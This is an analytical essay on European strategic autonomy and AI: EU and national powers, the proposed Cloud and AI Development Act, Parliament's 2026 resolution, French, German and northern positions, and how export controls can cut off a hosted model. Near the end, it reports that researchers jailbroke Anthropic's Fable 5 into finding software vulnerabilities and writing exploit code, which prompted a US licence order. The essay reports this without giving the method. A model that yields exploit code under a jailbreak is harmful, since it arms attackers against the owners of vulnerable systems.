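# Why European policymakers link in-house AI expertise to strategic autonomy

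## Strategic autonomy and the argument about AI

Strategic autonomy is the ability to decide and act on essential matters without another power's permission, with partners where possible and alone where necessary. The European Union (EU) borrowed the phrase from military planning, where it concerned troops, equipment and the factories that made the equipment. European institutions and governments now apply it to artificial intelligence. They argue that a region which gets its AI and military technology from abroad is less able to defend its values in dealings with other powers, and that Europe therefore needs more AI expertise of its own.

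People who accept one part of this argument often reject another. Someone can agree that Europe relies heavily on American AI but doubt that this weakens its position in negotiations. Someone can also accept that it does, but think that building AI at home is a poor way to reduce the problem.

A country can be autonomous without being self-sufficient. If it flies foreign fighter jets, it keeps its freedom to decide as long as it could continue flying them during a dispute with the seller's government. If it would have to ground them within weeks, it has lost some of that freedom, even if no dispute ever occurs. Chatham House's *EU leaders echo de Gaulle, saying Europe must depend on no-one* (2026), a commentary from the London policy institute, takes the same view of alliances, arguing that Europe needs allies but does not have to be dependent on them.

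### From arms factories to AI

According to *Strategic Autonomy*, a legal study of the term's history in EU policy, the French defence white paper of 1994 already used it. In 2013 the European Commission, the EU's executive, used it in a communication on the defence industry. Finabel (2023), an organisation for cooperation between European armies, quotes the key line, which calls for a Europe that can make its own decisions and carry them out "without depending on the capabilities of third parties".

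That December the European Council, where the EU's heads of state or government meet, welcomed the communication and adopted the phrase. Its *Conclusions* (2013) present a stronger defence industry as a way to enhance Europe's strategic autonomy and its ability to act with partners. Two paragraphs later the leaders called it essential to retain research expertise in critical defence technologies, which is close to what their successors now want for AI. In November 2016 the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, gave strategic autonomy its lasting definition as the "capacity to act autonomously when and where necessary and with partners wherever possible".

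The idea then spread well beyond defence. The European Parliament's *EU strategic autonomy 2013-2023* divides the decade into phases. Until 2016 the debate was mostly about security. From 2017 to 2019 it was about protecting European interests during Brexit, the first Trump presidency and China's growing assertiveness. In 2020 the pandemic turned attention to foreign supply chains. Since 2021 the concept has covered almost every policy area, including the EU's values, while officials have often preferred other names for it.

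Technological sovereignty is the EU's usual term for strategic autonomy applied to technology. It means having enough control over critical technologies to avoid harmful dependence. *The EU's Rise as a Defense Technological Power* (Csernatoni, 2021) described how the Commission extended the logic of defence autonomy to data, chips and AI. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) gives a fuller definition that includes the ability to develop, control and scale critical technologies as well as the reduction of dependencies. A government can control a system it did not develop if it holds a copy and employs people who understand it, and much of the disagreement about AI is over how much control this can provide.

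### Who decides

"Europe" here includes both national governments and the EU's institutions, which have different powers. SIEPS's *European Defence* points out that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. National governments own the forces, choose the weapons and decide when to use them. The EU's institutions have much more power over civilian technology.

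| Body | Civilian AI | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Proposes EU laws and helps enforce them | Supports defence research and industry; cannot set national defence priorities |
| European Parliament | Adopts laws jointly with the Council | Scrutinises defence policy; usually co-legislates on the defence industry |
| Council of the EU | Adopts laws jointly with Parliament, mostly by qualified majority | Takes decisions on common defence policy, generally by unanimity |
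| National governments | Apply EU law and buy for their own administrations | Own, buy and command military systems |
| NATO | None | Agrees principles and common standards among allies |

Unanimity means one government can block a decision the others support. The European Parliament's *Common security and defence policy* lists two exceptions where a qualified majority is enough: decisions on the European Defence Agency, which helps governments develop military capabilities together, and on Permanent Structured Cooperation, a framework for joint projects. According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026), the EU budget can support the defence industry but cannot, in principle, pay for military operations.

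NATO is separate from the EU, but 23 of the 27 EU members belong to it, and it remains the foundation of their collective defence. NATO members adopted a strategy on military AI in 2021 and revised it in 2024. The strategy includes principles of responsible use, but each ally still runs its own forces.

Governments protect this arrangement. IRIS's *Defence* (2025) recounts that in October 2025 the European Council did not approve the Commission's roadmap for defence readiness and called instead for a stronger European Defence Agency, which answers to the member states. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, excludes military uses. The Commission's technology package of 3 June 2026 includes the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which would grade cloud services by their independence from foreign control, but it leaves out initiatives on critical technologies for defence and space.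 So the EU has less power over military AI, where the autonomy argument is sharpest, than over civilian AI.

### What an AI service rests on

The two fields are hard to separate in practice because armies draw on the same AI supply chain as everyone else. For example, an officer at a military headquarters might use an application to sort drone images. The application relies on a model, the trained software that recognises vehicles or summarises reports. This may be a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters users can download and run on their own computers, so the maker cannot switch off existing copies. The model runs in a data centre, often owned by a hyperscaler, a very large cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The data centre uses specialised chips. Each layer also involves people who know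 how to build, test and repair it.

A European company can write an application but run it on an American model, in an American company's cloud, on chips made in East Asia. Buyers therefore learn little from the seller's nationality about who could interrupt the service. Building a separate supply chain for military AI would be very expensive. Clapp (2025) observes in *Defence and artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that companies can afford to develop the most advanced chips mainly because they sell them first to civilian customers.

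### Two senses of in-house expertise

The term "in-house" is ambiguous when applied to the last layer, people. In the narrow sense, in-house AI expertise means public bodies under European authority that can build, test, buy, run or regulate AI. These include the European Defence Agency, the AI Office, which plays the central part in implementing the AI Act, and France's Ministerial Agency for Artificial Intelligence in Defence, which was founded in May 2024 with a budget of €300 million. The wide sense adds European universities and companies, such as the defence contractor Thales, the German start-up Helsing and the French model developer Mistral.

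In-house engineers and European AI companies do different jobs. A public engineer can tell a minister whether a foreign system works as the seller promised, or whether the contract permits remote changes, but a small team of such engineers cannot replace the system if it becomes unavailable. A European company might be able to, but it has shareholders and sales targets, and its own products may depend on foreign chips or cloud services. A government that relies on the company's word about those products still depends on a supplier's claims, though the problem is smaller than with a foreign supplier.

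Because defence is national, it also matters which member state has the AI expertise. Clapp reports that two member states account for over 80 per cent of the EU's spending on defence research and technology. For most of the others, "European" military AI would still come from another country. It matters a great deal that this country would be a fellow member under the same treaties, but its government would have its own interests and export rules.

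### The values at stake

Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union lists the Union's founding values, including "human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and respect for human rights". Article 3(5) commits the Union to uphold and promote its values and interests in the wider world and to contribute to "the strict observance and the development of international law". Four more specific commitments come up in the debate about AI.

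Fundamental rights have the firmest legal footing, since Article 6 gives the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights the same legal value as the treaties. AI-assisted surveillance can threaten two of these rights, privacy and protection from discrimination. The law of war falls under the treaty's commitment to international law. Its most important principles for AI are distinction, the duty to tell combatants from civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Democratic rule-making rests on Article 10, which bases the Union on representative democracy. The concern is whether Europe's elected representatives can make and keep AI rules when a foreign government objects.

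Human control of force has a weaker legal basis, since no treaty article mentions it. It comes from later political choices, and Clapp sets out the main ones. The European Parliament has repeatedly called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Under its rules, the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development, cannot fund such weapons when they select and strike people. What counts as meaningful control is still in dispute.

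Greater autonomy would not settle these questions by itself, because a government with more freedom to act can use it to keep strict rules or to avoid them. During the negotiations on the AI Act, some member states, especially France, pushed for the military exemption to preserve Europe's strategic autonomy.

### The argument in six steps

Officials and analysts seldom lay out the whole argument in one place. Put together from its usual parts, it runs as follows.

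1. AI matters to military and diplomatic power. The European Court of Auditors calls a technological edge decisive for military superiority. ICDS's *The Neo-Prime Time. Scaling Up Europe’s Defence AI Industry* (2026), a brief from Estonia's International Centre for Defence and Security, appeals to past wars, in which nations that absorbed new military technology gained an advantage over those that fell behind.
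2. Europe gets much of its AI from abroad. Blockmans (2026), in *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda*, describes the United States and China as dominant in key areas of frontier AI, cloud computing, digital platforms and semiconductors.
3. A supplier, or the government with power over it, can withdraw the AI, inspect the data that passes through it, or shape how it behaves.
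4. The interests or values of that supplier or government may diverge from Europe's. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) holds that this has already begun: Europeans assumed that American weapons with AI would go on complying with principles the allies had agreed, and the second Trump administration then set aside many of the concerns behind those principles.
5. Europe then pays more to stand by its values, or gives way in advance. Chatham House asks whether Europe's alignment with its partners will be something it chooses or something others take for granted.
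6. Capability and knowledge at home lower that price. They do so by improving Europe's fallback, which is what a buyer can still do if the supplier withdraws. The better the fallback, the weaker the supplier's threat.

Analysts can use market shares and contracts to measure how much AI Europe buys abroad, layer by layer. Lawyers and engineers are needed to determine whether a foreign company or government could cut off, read or alter a service. Both are questions of fact, but the importance of AI to power is partly a forecast. Clapp recalls that tanks appeared in the First World War but showed their full potential only with the German tactics of the Second, and military AI may likewise depend on doctrines that nobody has worked out yet.

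Divergence takes more judgement to assess. Two governments' published rules on military AI are easy to compare, but it is harder to tell whether a gap between them will last, or whether it reflects different values rather than different ideas about how fast to move. The claim that dependence constrains governments is harder still to test, because it concerns cause and effect where the evidence is thin. A government that quietly drops a plan because it expects a threat leaves much less of a record than an open threat would, and from outside it looks much like a government that changed its mind. Assessing the benefit of capability at home means comparing today's Europe with one that does not yet exist. Even if the benefit were clear, whether it is worth the money would be a political choice.

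The case for building AI at home depends on all six steps. If AI added little to power, losing access would be a nuisance. If Europe could already supply itself at every layer, or if its armies held working copies of everything they needed on machines they controlled, a foreign government would have little to withdraw. Divergence is the most difficult step to refute, because the claim is only that the supplier's government and Europe may come to have different aims. A critic would need confidence that they will share the same aims for as long as the systems stay in service. Even if their aims diverged, the disagreement could do Europe almost no harm if the supplier would lose as much from a rupture as Europe would, or if Europe already had a good fallback.

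Building European AI systems might not help, even if dependence on foreign suppliers is a real problem. The systems might arrive too late, or perform too poorly, to serve as a fallback. They might also run on the same foreign chips and cloud services as the products they replace, which would leave Europe exposed to the same threat from the suppliers of those chips and services. Or a second foreign supplier, or an open-weight model on European machines, might protect Europe just as well for less money. Europe would then still need people who could choose, test and run the model, but it would have much less reason to build its own.

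## How European institutions and governments put the case

Officials rarely present all six steps of the argument. They choose a reason that suits their audience and the legal powers of their office, and each reason supports a somewhat different policy. Common reasons are freedom to act in defence, protection of values and rights, economic competitiveness, and continuity of essential services. All four appear in the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA, 2026), mostly in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose.

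### Four ways of wording the case

The defence version of the case is the oldest. In 2021 Jiří Šedivý, then head of the European Defence Agency, wrote that if the EU was to be a credible provider of security and a trusted partner, AI "must be in the centre of our capability development" (quoted in Calderaro and Blumfelde, *Artificial intelligence and EU security*, 2022). He assumes that AI will matter greatly in war and that partners judge the EU by what its forces can do. He concludes that governments should prioritise AI when they plan new equipment together, which supports the case for joint research through his agency and the European Defence Fund.

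Šedivý's demand does not require European AI, since an army could meet it with American software. The case for European AI depends on the further concern that the seller might withhold that software. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, spoke in June 2026, just after a US government order led the American developer Anthropic to suspend two of its models. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that the most capable models, used in drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity, now separate the winners of wars from the losers. This claim is more demanding than Šedivý's, because if the best models decide wars, a fallback that is a year behind may not be good enough, and a government would need its own frontier capability or a very reliable ally.

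The Commission makes its main argument about values in recital 16 of CADA, which says that Europe must be able to develop and govern frontier AI so that the transition is "aligned with Union values, safety standards and long-term economic interests". The Commission assumes that a model's developers influence the values it carries, and that regulation cannot fully make up for taking no part in its development. It concludes that the EU should support its own frontier projects, chiefly with computing time.

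The argument is weakest where it moves from governing AI to developing it. The AI Act already governs models sold in Europe, including foreign ones, and the Commission does not explain in the recital what a European developer would add. A company in Paris or Munich can build an intrusive surveillance product as easily as one in California. Elsewhere in the proposal, the Commission argues more concretely that the largest cloud companies are subject to foreign laws that can force them to hand over data, and that those laws may conflict with fundamental rights in the EU. Lawyers can check that claim, since it is about access to data. The claim about the values inside a model needs different evidence, and the Commission offers little of it.

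The Commission puts competitiveness first in the proposal. In recital 1 it calls AI "a fundamental driver of competitiveness" and concludes that the EU should innovate more and strengthen its technological sovereignty. The industrial policies that follow aim to triple data centre capacity in five to seven years and to support European suppliers. The Commission assumes here that a region has to make AI to gain from it. That is doubtful as a general rule, since most countries that profited from the personal computer made neither the chips nor the operating system. The assumption is more plausible if suppliers can raise prices at will, or if they keep their best models for domestic customers.

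Politicians often describe competitiveness as a race. *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (Euronews, 2026) reports that an EU envoy announced that deadline at the end of November. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that talk of a race suits the companies that build the technology, and that closing a gap of a few percentage points in capability might not be worth the cost. If Europe has not caught up by the middle of 2028, the competitiveness argument would also give it a reason to stop trying, even though it would need a fallback as much as before.

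This wording is prominent for a legal reason. The treaties let the EU pass laws to improve the single market and support the competitiveness of industry, and the Commission bases CADA on those two powers. The EU has no comparable power over national security, so officials who worry mainly about Washington still have to justify the law in terms of markets. The phrase "public order" also recurs in the proposal for a legal reason. The EU has opened many public contracts to foreign companies under a World Trade Organization agreement, which permits exceptions where they are necessary to protect public order or safety. The text of a draft law is therefore not a reliable guide to which reason matters most to the people who wrote it. National leaders face fewer such limits but have chosen similar themes. EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center* (2026) reports that they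 put investment, infrastructure and energy at the centre of their AI talks in Dublin on 13 November 2026.

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen stressed continuity of service when she presented the package that includes CADA. Nolan quotes her saying that Europe must not rely on outsiders for the technology that keeps "our hospitals running, our energy grids stable". She assumes that a foreign supplier might stop, or have to stop, at a bad moment. In recital 50, the Commission lists the risks, which range from sabotage and remote control to embargoes, sanctions and monopoly pricing. The policy is to require the cloud services that public bodies buy to be more independent of foreign control.

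Taken literally, von der Leyen's sentence rules out any dependence at all, which is much more than hospitals need. A second supplier or a tested backup might be enough to keep the service running. European suppliers can fail too. In 2021 a fire destroyed a data centre of the French company OVHcloud in Strasbourg. The proposal is more modest than the speech, since the Commission expects that most public services would not need its highest levels of protection and asks buyers to consider using more than one cloud provider.

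The differences between the four wordings matter when a government chooses what to buy. Suppose it runs an American open-weight model on its own machines. That may be enough for continuity. It would help a European army for as long as the model stayed close enough to the frontier. How well the model reflected European values would depend on whether the government's engineers could test and retrain it. European AI companies would gain little, and some would lose a customer. A single purchase may therefore not deliver everything ministers are asking for when they cite all four reasons in one speech.

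### Parliament's resolution of January 2026

The broadest political statement of the case is a resolution that the European Parliament adopted on 22 January 2026. Parliament's official summary, *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*, records 471 votes to 68, with 71 abstentions. The text is an own-initiative resolution, which members wrote without a proposal from the Commission, and it is not legally binding.

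The European Parliament's *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2026) defines European sovereignty as the ability to become more capable, resilient and secure by cutting strategic dependencies and "preventing reliance on foreign actors and single service providers". It defines technological sovereignty as "the capacity to design, develop and scale up digital technologies" needed for the economy, citizens' welfare and the EU's open strategic autonomy. MEPs add that this includes making autonomous decisions and working with trusted countries outside the EU.

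The two definitions are not fully consistent. A government that runs its tax system on Canadian software is both working with a trusted partner and relying on a foreign actor, and Parliament does not explain which description counts. A ministry with only one European supplier would also fail the test on single providers, so the problem is partly ownership and partly the number of alternatives.

Parliament discusses values mostly outside its passages on AI. The four paragraphs under the heading "AI systems" cover investment, computing power, data and the harm done by slow deployment, but not rights or democracy. Members raise those subjects in the introduction, where they argue that the growing power of non-EU companies limits Europe's "control over its digital economy, society and democracy", and name AI among the areas where dependence is excessive. They want a digital industry that adheres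 to European values, and public digital infrastructure based on those values but open to like-minded partners. According to one preliminary clause, models that run on ordinary hardware at moderate cost let more people shape how AI is built and used, which makes its use more democratic.

Members' most specific claim about values is that the EU "must remain sovereign in enforcing its laws". As evidence, they cite the travel bans that the United States imposed on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who played a key role in the EU's digital rules, and on four civil society leaders who work to hold online platforms to account. They also defend a €120 million fine against the social network X and insist that large platforms add safeguards when they introduce generative AI. The bans are good evidence that Washington objects to European digital law and will put pressure on people associated with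 it, but they are weak evidence that Europe needs its own AI models, because a government can refuse entry to a foreigner whether or not that person's country buys its technology.

The resolution links sovereignty to expertise, mostly in the labour market as a whole. Members call for more expertise in emerging technologies and ask national governments to keep European talent and attract more from abroad. They note that 60 per cent of EU companies report trouble recruiting skilled people in areas such as AI and cybersecurity. They pay much less attention to whether a ministry employs anyone who can test what it buys.

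The history of the resolution shows that politicians with very different views want to use the word "sovereignty". *Europe Talks Digital Sovereignty* (2025), a commentary from the digital policy group Open Future, describes an unusual process in the industry committee. The rapporteur, the member responsible for the draft, was Sarah Knafo of Reconquête, a far-right French party. In June 2025 four groups replaced her draft with their own: the centre-right European People's Party, the centre-left Socialists and Democrats, the liberal Renew Europe, and the Greens/EFA. The final resolution names Reconquête among the parties that, in Parliament's words, repeat "narratives originating from outside the EU" and weaken its digital laws.

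The four groups use "sovereignty" to mean the Union's sovereignty, including the enforcement of its digital laws, while a nationalist can use the word to mean a single state's freedom, including freedom from those laws. A large vote for "technological sovereignty" therefore shows broad concern about dependence. It is a less reliable guide to which of CADA's detailed rules the same members will support, because no company loses a contract over a non-binding text.

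### France, Germany and the Atlantic-minded north

National governments, which control the armed forces, also differ. In *Not smart enough*, a 2019 paper for the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Ulrike Franke compared the approaches of France, Germany and the UK to AI and put France and Germany at opposite ends of the range. France treated AI as part of geopolitical competition and was clearly interested in its military uses, while Germany saw it only as an economic and social issue.

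The two governments prepared their strategies in ways that fit this finding. A team of experts under Cédric Villani, a member of parliament for President Macron's party, wrote the French strategy. The German one came out of a consultation across ministries, led by the research, economy and labour ministries. Franke thought some national differences had deep philosophical or cultural roots and would probably last for some time.

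France has continued in the same direction and created institutions to support it. In 2022 Calderaro and Blumfelde found that France was still the only member state with a published strategy for military AI, and in 2024 the country founded its agency for AI in defence. French politicians outside the government now talk about AI in much the same way as Macron's ministers, which suggests the position would survive a change of president.

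Germany has moved further from its 2019 position and no longer seems to see AI only as an economic and social matter. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it set up a €100 billion special fund for its armed forces. In 2023 it chose Sweden's Saab and Germany's Helsing to equip some of its Eurofighter jets with electronic warfare systems that use AI.

The French and German governments increasingly act together on civilian technology. Nolan lists both, along with the Netherlands, among the governments that have moved public-sector systems off Microsoft. The three countries also champion a European consortium for digital commons, which Open Future describes as shared, open systems under collective governance. In November 2025, Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz attended a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin.

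The gap has narrowed, mainly because Germany changed. Some of the old difference in emphasis seems to remain. Germany's best-known contribution is its Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays to maintain open-source software that anyone may use. French debate tends to return to Mistral, a national champion. This contrast is an impression from a few policies, and Helsing could count as a German champion of the same kind. Franke was probably right that national habits would last, but the war and the change in Washington moved German policy faster than one would expect from culture.

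Northern governments with close ties to the United States have usually accepted the goal of strategic autonomy but worried about the term. In March 2021, German chancellor Angela Merkel and the heads of government of Denmark, Estonia and Finland wrote to von der Leyen asking her to make Europe digitally sovereign. They explained that this meant building on strengths and reducing strategic weaknesses, not excluding others or protecting European companies from competition, and they committed to open markets.

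Security explains part of this caution. Estonia and Finland border Russia, and NATO, which protects them, relies heavily on American forces and weapons. Finland joined only in 2023, but it had bought American fighters for decades. If talk of sovereignty persuades Washington that Europe wants to manage without American help, these countries would be the first at risk. They also have small economies and less to gain from rules that steer contracts to European companies, because many of those companies are French or German.

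The letter dates from the first weeks of the Biden presidency, when it was easier to assume that American and European aims would stay close. That assumption has since weakened in northern Europe too. After the suspension in June 2026, Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not keep building its technology on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. She does not speak for the Finnish government, and one statement made during a crisis does not show that policy has changed, but French politicians said very similar things that week.

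### Reactions to the June 2026 suspension

Several French politicians described the suspension as someone pulling the plug. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, compared AI to electricity and the internet and argued that if other people control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a 2027 presidential candidate, applied the same image to the whole nation.

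The liberals in the European Parliament were blunter. In Renew Europe's *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026), the Dutch member Bart Groothuis warned that Europe would face "digital colonization" without its own language models and open-weight models. His French colleague Christophe Grudler spoke of an American "kill-switch" and wanted billions of euros for European AI.

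Groothuis also argued that software everywhere has security flaws, but the restriction left the work of reducing the danger to Americans alone. His point was that defenders outside the United States had lost a tool while the flaws in their own systems remained. This is a stronger argument than the talk of colonies because it is specific about who is worse off and how. It supports access to a model good enough to find the flaws. A European model would help only if it were that good, and Mistral's models lagged behind their American counterparts at the time.

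Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed another remedy, which was for the EU to pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. The proposal rests on the premise that Europe should not rely on American permission, but it calls for several middle-sized powers to act together. Each would then depend on the others, presumably with less risk that one of them could dictate terms.

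Commission officials took a different tone. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, replied to Washington that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and would remain a trusted partner. She described powerful models as a shared global challenge and called for cooperation on them. The Commission had already warned that emergency measures against the risks of advanced AI should not discriminate against partners. Yet AFP's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI* also reports that she said the dispute "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" and urged the swift adoption of the June package.

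Nine days later Roberto Viola, who runs the Commission's digital department, presented the sovereignty agenda as a bid for trusted cooperation with the United States. *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports his warning that if Washington limited access to frontier models, Europeans would fear that a critical technology could be "switched on and off" from abroad, and their policy might become more defensive.

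Some of the contrast comes from the jobs these people hold. The Commission deals with the American government and wanted access back, so it had a reason to sound like a reliable customer. A member of parliament or a presidential candidate has no such talks to protect. Viola's warning can also be read as bargaining with Washington, because it implies that restrictions would cost American companies business in Europe. The forecast may still be sincere, but Viola has an interest in people believing it.

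The main disagreement is over what Europe should want from the United States. Virkkunen and Viola want dependable access as well as a smaller, safer dependence. Groothuis and Grudler put European models first, but their group rejects isolation in its statement. Virkkunen likewise told the Web Summit in November that Europe must cut risky dependencies but that sovereignty means neither isolation nor protectionism (Rocha, 2026, *União Europeia tem de "conseguir cortar dependências arriscadas" na tecnologia*). Both sides could vote for the same law, but they would probably disagree about spending, since a European frontier model costs far more than a better contract and a backup.

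### Critics of the vocabulary

Calderaro and Blumfelde make the most developed academic criticism, in a paper subtitled "the false promise of digital sovereignty". They divide AI into data, algorithms and hardware, and argue that a country is sovereign over AI only if it is sovereign over all three. On data, in their account, the EU had the General Data Protection Regulation, which foreign companies must obey when they handle Europeans' data. On algorithms, it was trying to make companies more accountable. On hardware, it had plans and worries about Chinese equipment, but no industry able to compete with the leaders.

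Regulation of this kind, they conclude, lets the EU influence a field without contributing to it. They attribute this weakness partly to money, citing figures that put private investment in American AI companies at more than eight times that in the EU, and partly to defence. American and Chinese leaders tie their AI industries to national security, whereas the EU had no coherent defence strategy that would let it do the same. The EU's main security strategy of 2022 mentioned AI four times in 64 pages. Of the 60 joint projects under Permanent Structured Cooperation, only one, on unmanned anti-submarine systems, mentioned AI directly.

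Some of this is out of date. It predates Mistral, which was reportedly in talks in June 2026 to raise money at a $23.2 billion valuation. The Commission's package aims for about €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud, AI and open-source software. But the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from, so for now the package is better evidence of ambition than of capacity.

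A more basic objection to Calderaro and Blumfelde is that they mostly measure the EU against global leadership in AI, while strategic autonomy requires less. A government that can keep its hospitals and air defences working through a dispute has gained something even if other countries have better models. But critics can fairly judge European officials by the stricter standard, because the officials have adopted it themselves. Parliament wants Europe to be a global leader in training AI models, and in recital 1 the Commission commits the Union to becoming a global leader in AI. The three-part test is also still useful for assessing weaker claims, because a European model that runs on American chips is only partly European.

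The Left, the group furthest to the left in the European Parliament, objects to the EU's growing role in defence and calls it militarisation. Applied to AI, the objection is that sovereignty sounds like a matter of hospitals and privacy but also opens the way to public money for weapons. CADA, a civilian law, offers some support for this. In recital 20 the Commission wants secure computing infrastructure for training and using defence models, and in recital 19 it suggests that the new programmes could support advanced defence capabilities. The law's definition of "control", which helps determine whether a cloud provider counts as foreign, comes from the European Defence Fund regulation.

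Calderaro and Blumfelde, writing from a less partisan position, end with a related worry. They write that the EU's largely civilian and regulatory character may be the reason it exists, and that with an advanced defence strategy based on AI it would start to look like "a rather different beast".

Supporters have two good answers. First, European armies will use AI whether or not the EU pays for it, and if they cannot buy it at home they will buy it abroad, where European parliaments have less say over how it works. Second, the EU has used its money to set limits, for example by banning the Defence Fund from paying for some autonomous weapons. The first answer will not satisfy someone who thinks Europe should have fewer military AI systems, because that person sees a cheaper and more reliable European supply as part of the problem. That disagreement is about defence policy, and a better choice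 of words would not resolve it.

Szczepanski (2026), in *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions*, complains that the CADA proposal uses "sovereign" or "sovereignty" at least 72 times in 129 pages without defining either. The count looks right, as about 55 of the uses come before Article 10. Article 2 defines 23 terms, including "frontier AI", "AI agent" and even "hardware", but not "sovereignty" or "sovereign cloud".

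Recital 61 comes closest to a definition. It says the Commission's aims should be understood as the capacity to act autonomously where necessary while staying engaged with international partners, which is almost the formula for strategic autonomy that ministers adopted in 2016. This explanation applies only to the first three of the proposal's four levels of protection for cloud services, not to the strictest.

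In January, Parliament asked the Commission to define "sovereign cloud" in the new law and to state where the term would apply. National ministers had asked instead for common criteria for sovereign cloud services, which is closer to what the Commission supplied. The Commission can fairly reply that the criteria are enough for legal purposes. A hospital that buys a cloud service needs to know which level the service has reached, and an auditor can check that without having to define sovereignty.

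This reply is sound as long as the criteria stay the same. But the proposal would let the Commission update them through delegated acts, a procedure for amending parts of a law without passing a new one. A company that thought the new criteria went beyond the law's purpose would then have no definition to cite in its objection, and neither would a critic who thought them too weak.

Critics disagree about whether the Commission's proposal demands too much independence or too little. *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, accepts the goal of less dependence. But it argues that the proposal's highest levels require insulation from foreign law, ownership and supply chains, which it considers different from sovereignty and unrealistic for the services Europe most needs. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who heads the EuroStack Industry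 Initiative, called the package "very feeble" and said that American pressure had led the Commission to weaken its rules on buying European. The Commission has not defined how much independence it is aiming for, so neither criticism can be refuted from the text.

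## How a foreign government can cut off or reach into an AI service

How much independence Europe needs depends partly on what a foreign government can do to a service that a private company runs. It can order the company to stop serving foreigners or to hand over their data. Preparing for one of these orders may not protect a customer against the other.

### How the two powers work

Withdrawal usually begins with an export control, a government rule that forbids or licenses the transfer of a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most controls on civilian technology. It can publish a rule for a whole industry, or notify one company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that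 normally comes before a rule (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Commerce had sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

The company must then obey or risk prosecution. It can challenge the order in court, but it will normally comply first, because a judge may take weeks to decide and the penalties apply in the meantime.

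What the customer loses depends on how it gets the model. With a hosted model, the customer sends each request over the internet to computers that the supplier controls, and receives only the answer. If the supplier stops answering, the customer has no copy of the model to run. Running the model in a Frankfurt data centre does not help much, because the supplier still decides which requests to answer.

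A foreign government's legal reach into an AI service depends on extraterritorial law, which binds a company or person for conduct or data outside the country that made the law. Investigators serve a demand on the company in its home country, and the company retrieves the data from its servers in Europe. The service keeps running and the customer may never find out, so nobody outside the company and the government can say with confidence how often this happens.

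An open-weight model on the user's own machines is much less exposed, since existing copies keep working even if a government forbids the developer to publish the next version. American export rules also exempt software already in wide circulation, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. The developer never sees the user's requests, so it cannot hand them over. Most of this protection disappears if the user runs the model on rented American cloud servers, since a government can then send its orders to the cloud company.

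Armies also run software on closed networks with no internet connection, where the supplier cannot send a stop command or read what is stored. But models on these networks still need updates. A model that recognises vehicles in drone images will miss new types unless someone retrains it, and the buyer of a closed model may not have the right or the knowledge to do that. If the supplier's government blocks updates during a dispute, the system might work well at first but poorly a year later.

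| How the user runs the AI | After an order to stop | After a demand for data | What the user still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Access ends at once | The supplier hands over whatever it has kept | Another supplier, tested in advance |
| Open-weight model on own machines | Existing copies keep working; new versions may not arrive | The developer has no user data | Chips, power and staff who can run and retrain the model |
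| Licensed software on a closed military network | The system works until it needs a new licence, updates or parts | The supplier has no remote access to the data | Updates, fresh data and often the supplier's technicians |

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest example of withdrawal began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

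On Friday 12 June, at 5.21 pm in Washington and 11.21 pm in Brussels, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The letter required it to have a licence to give either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

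The stated reason was national security. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that officials used export controls only after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

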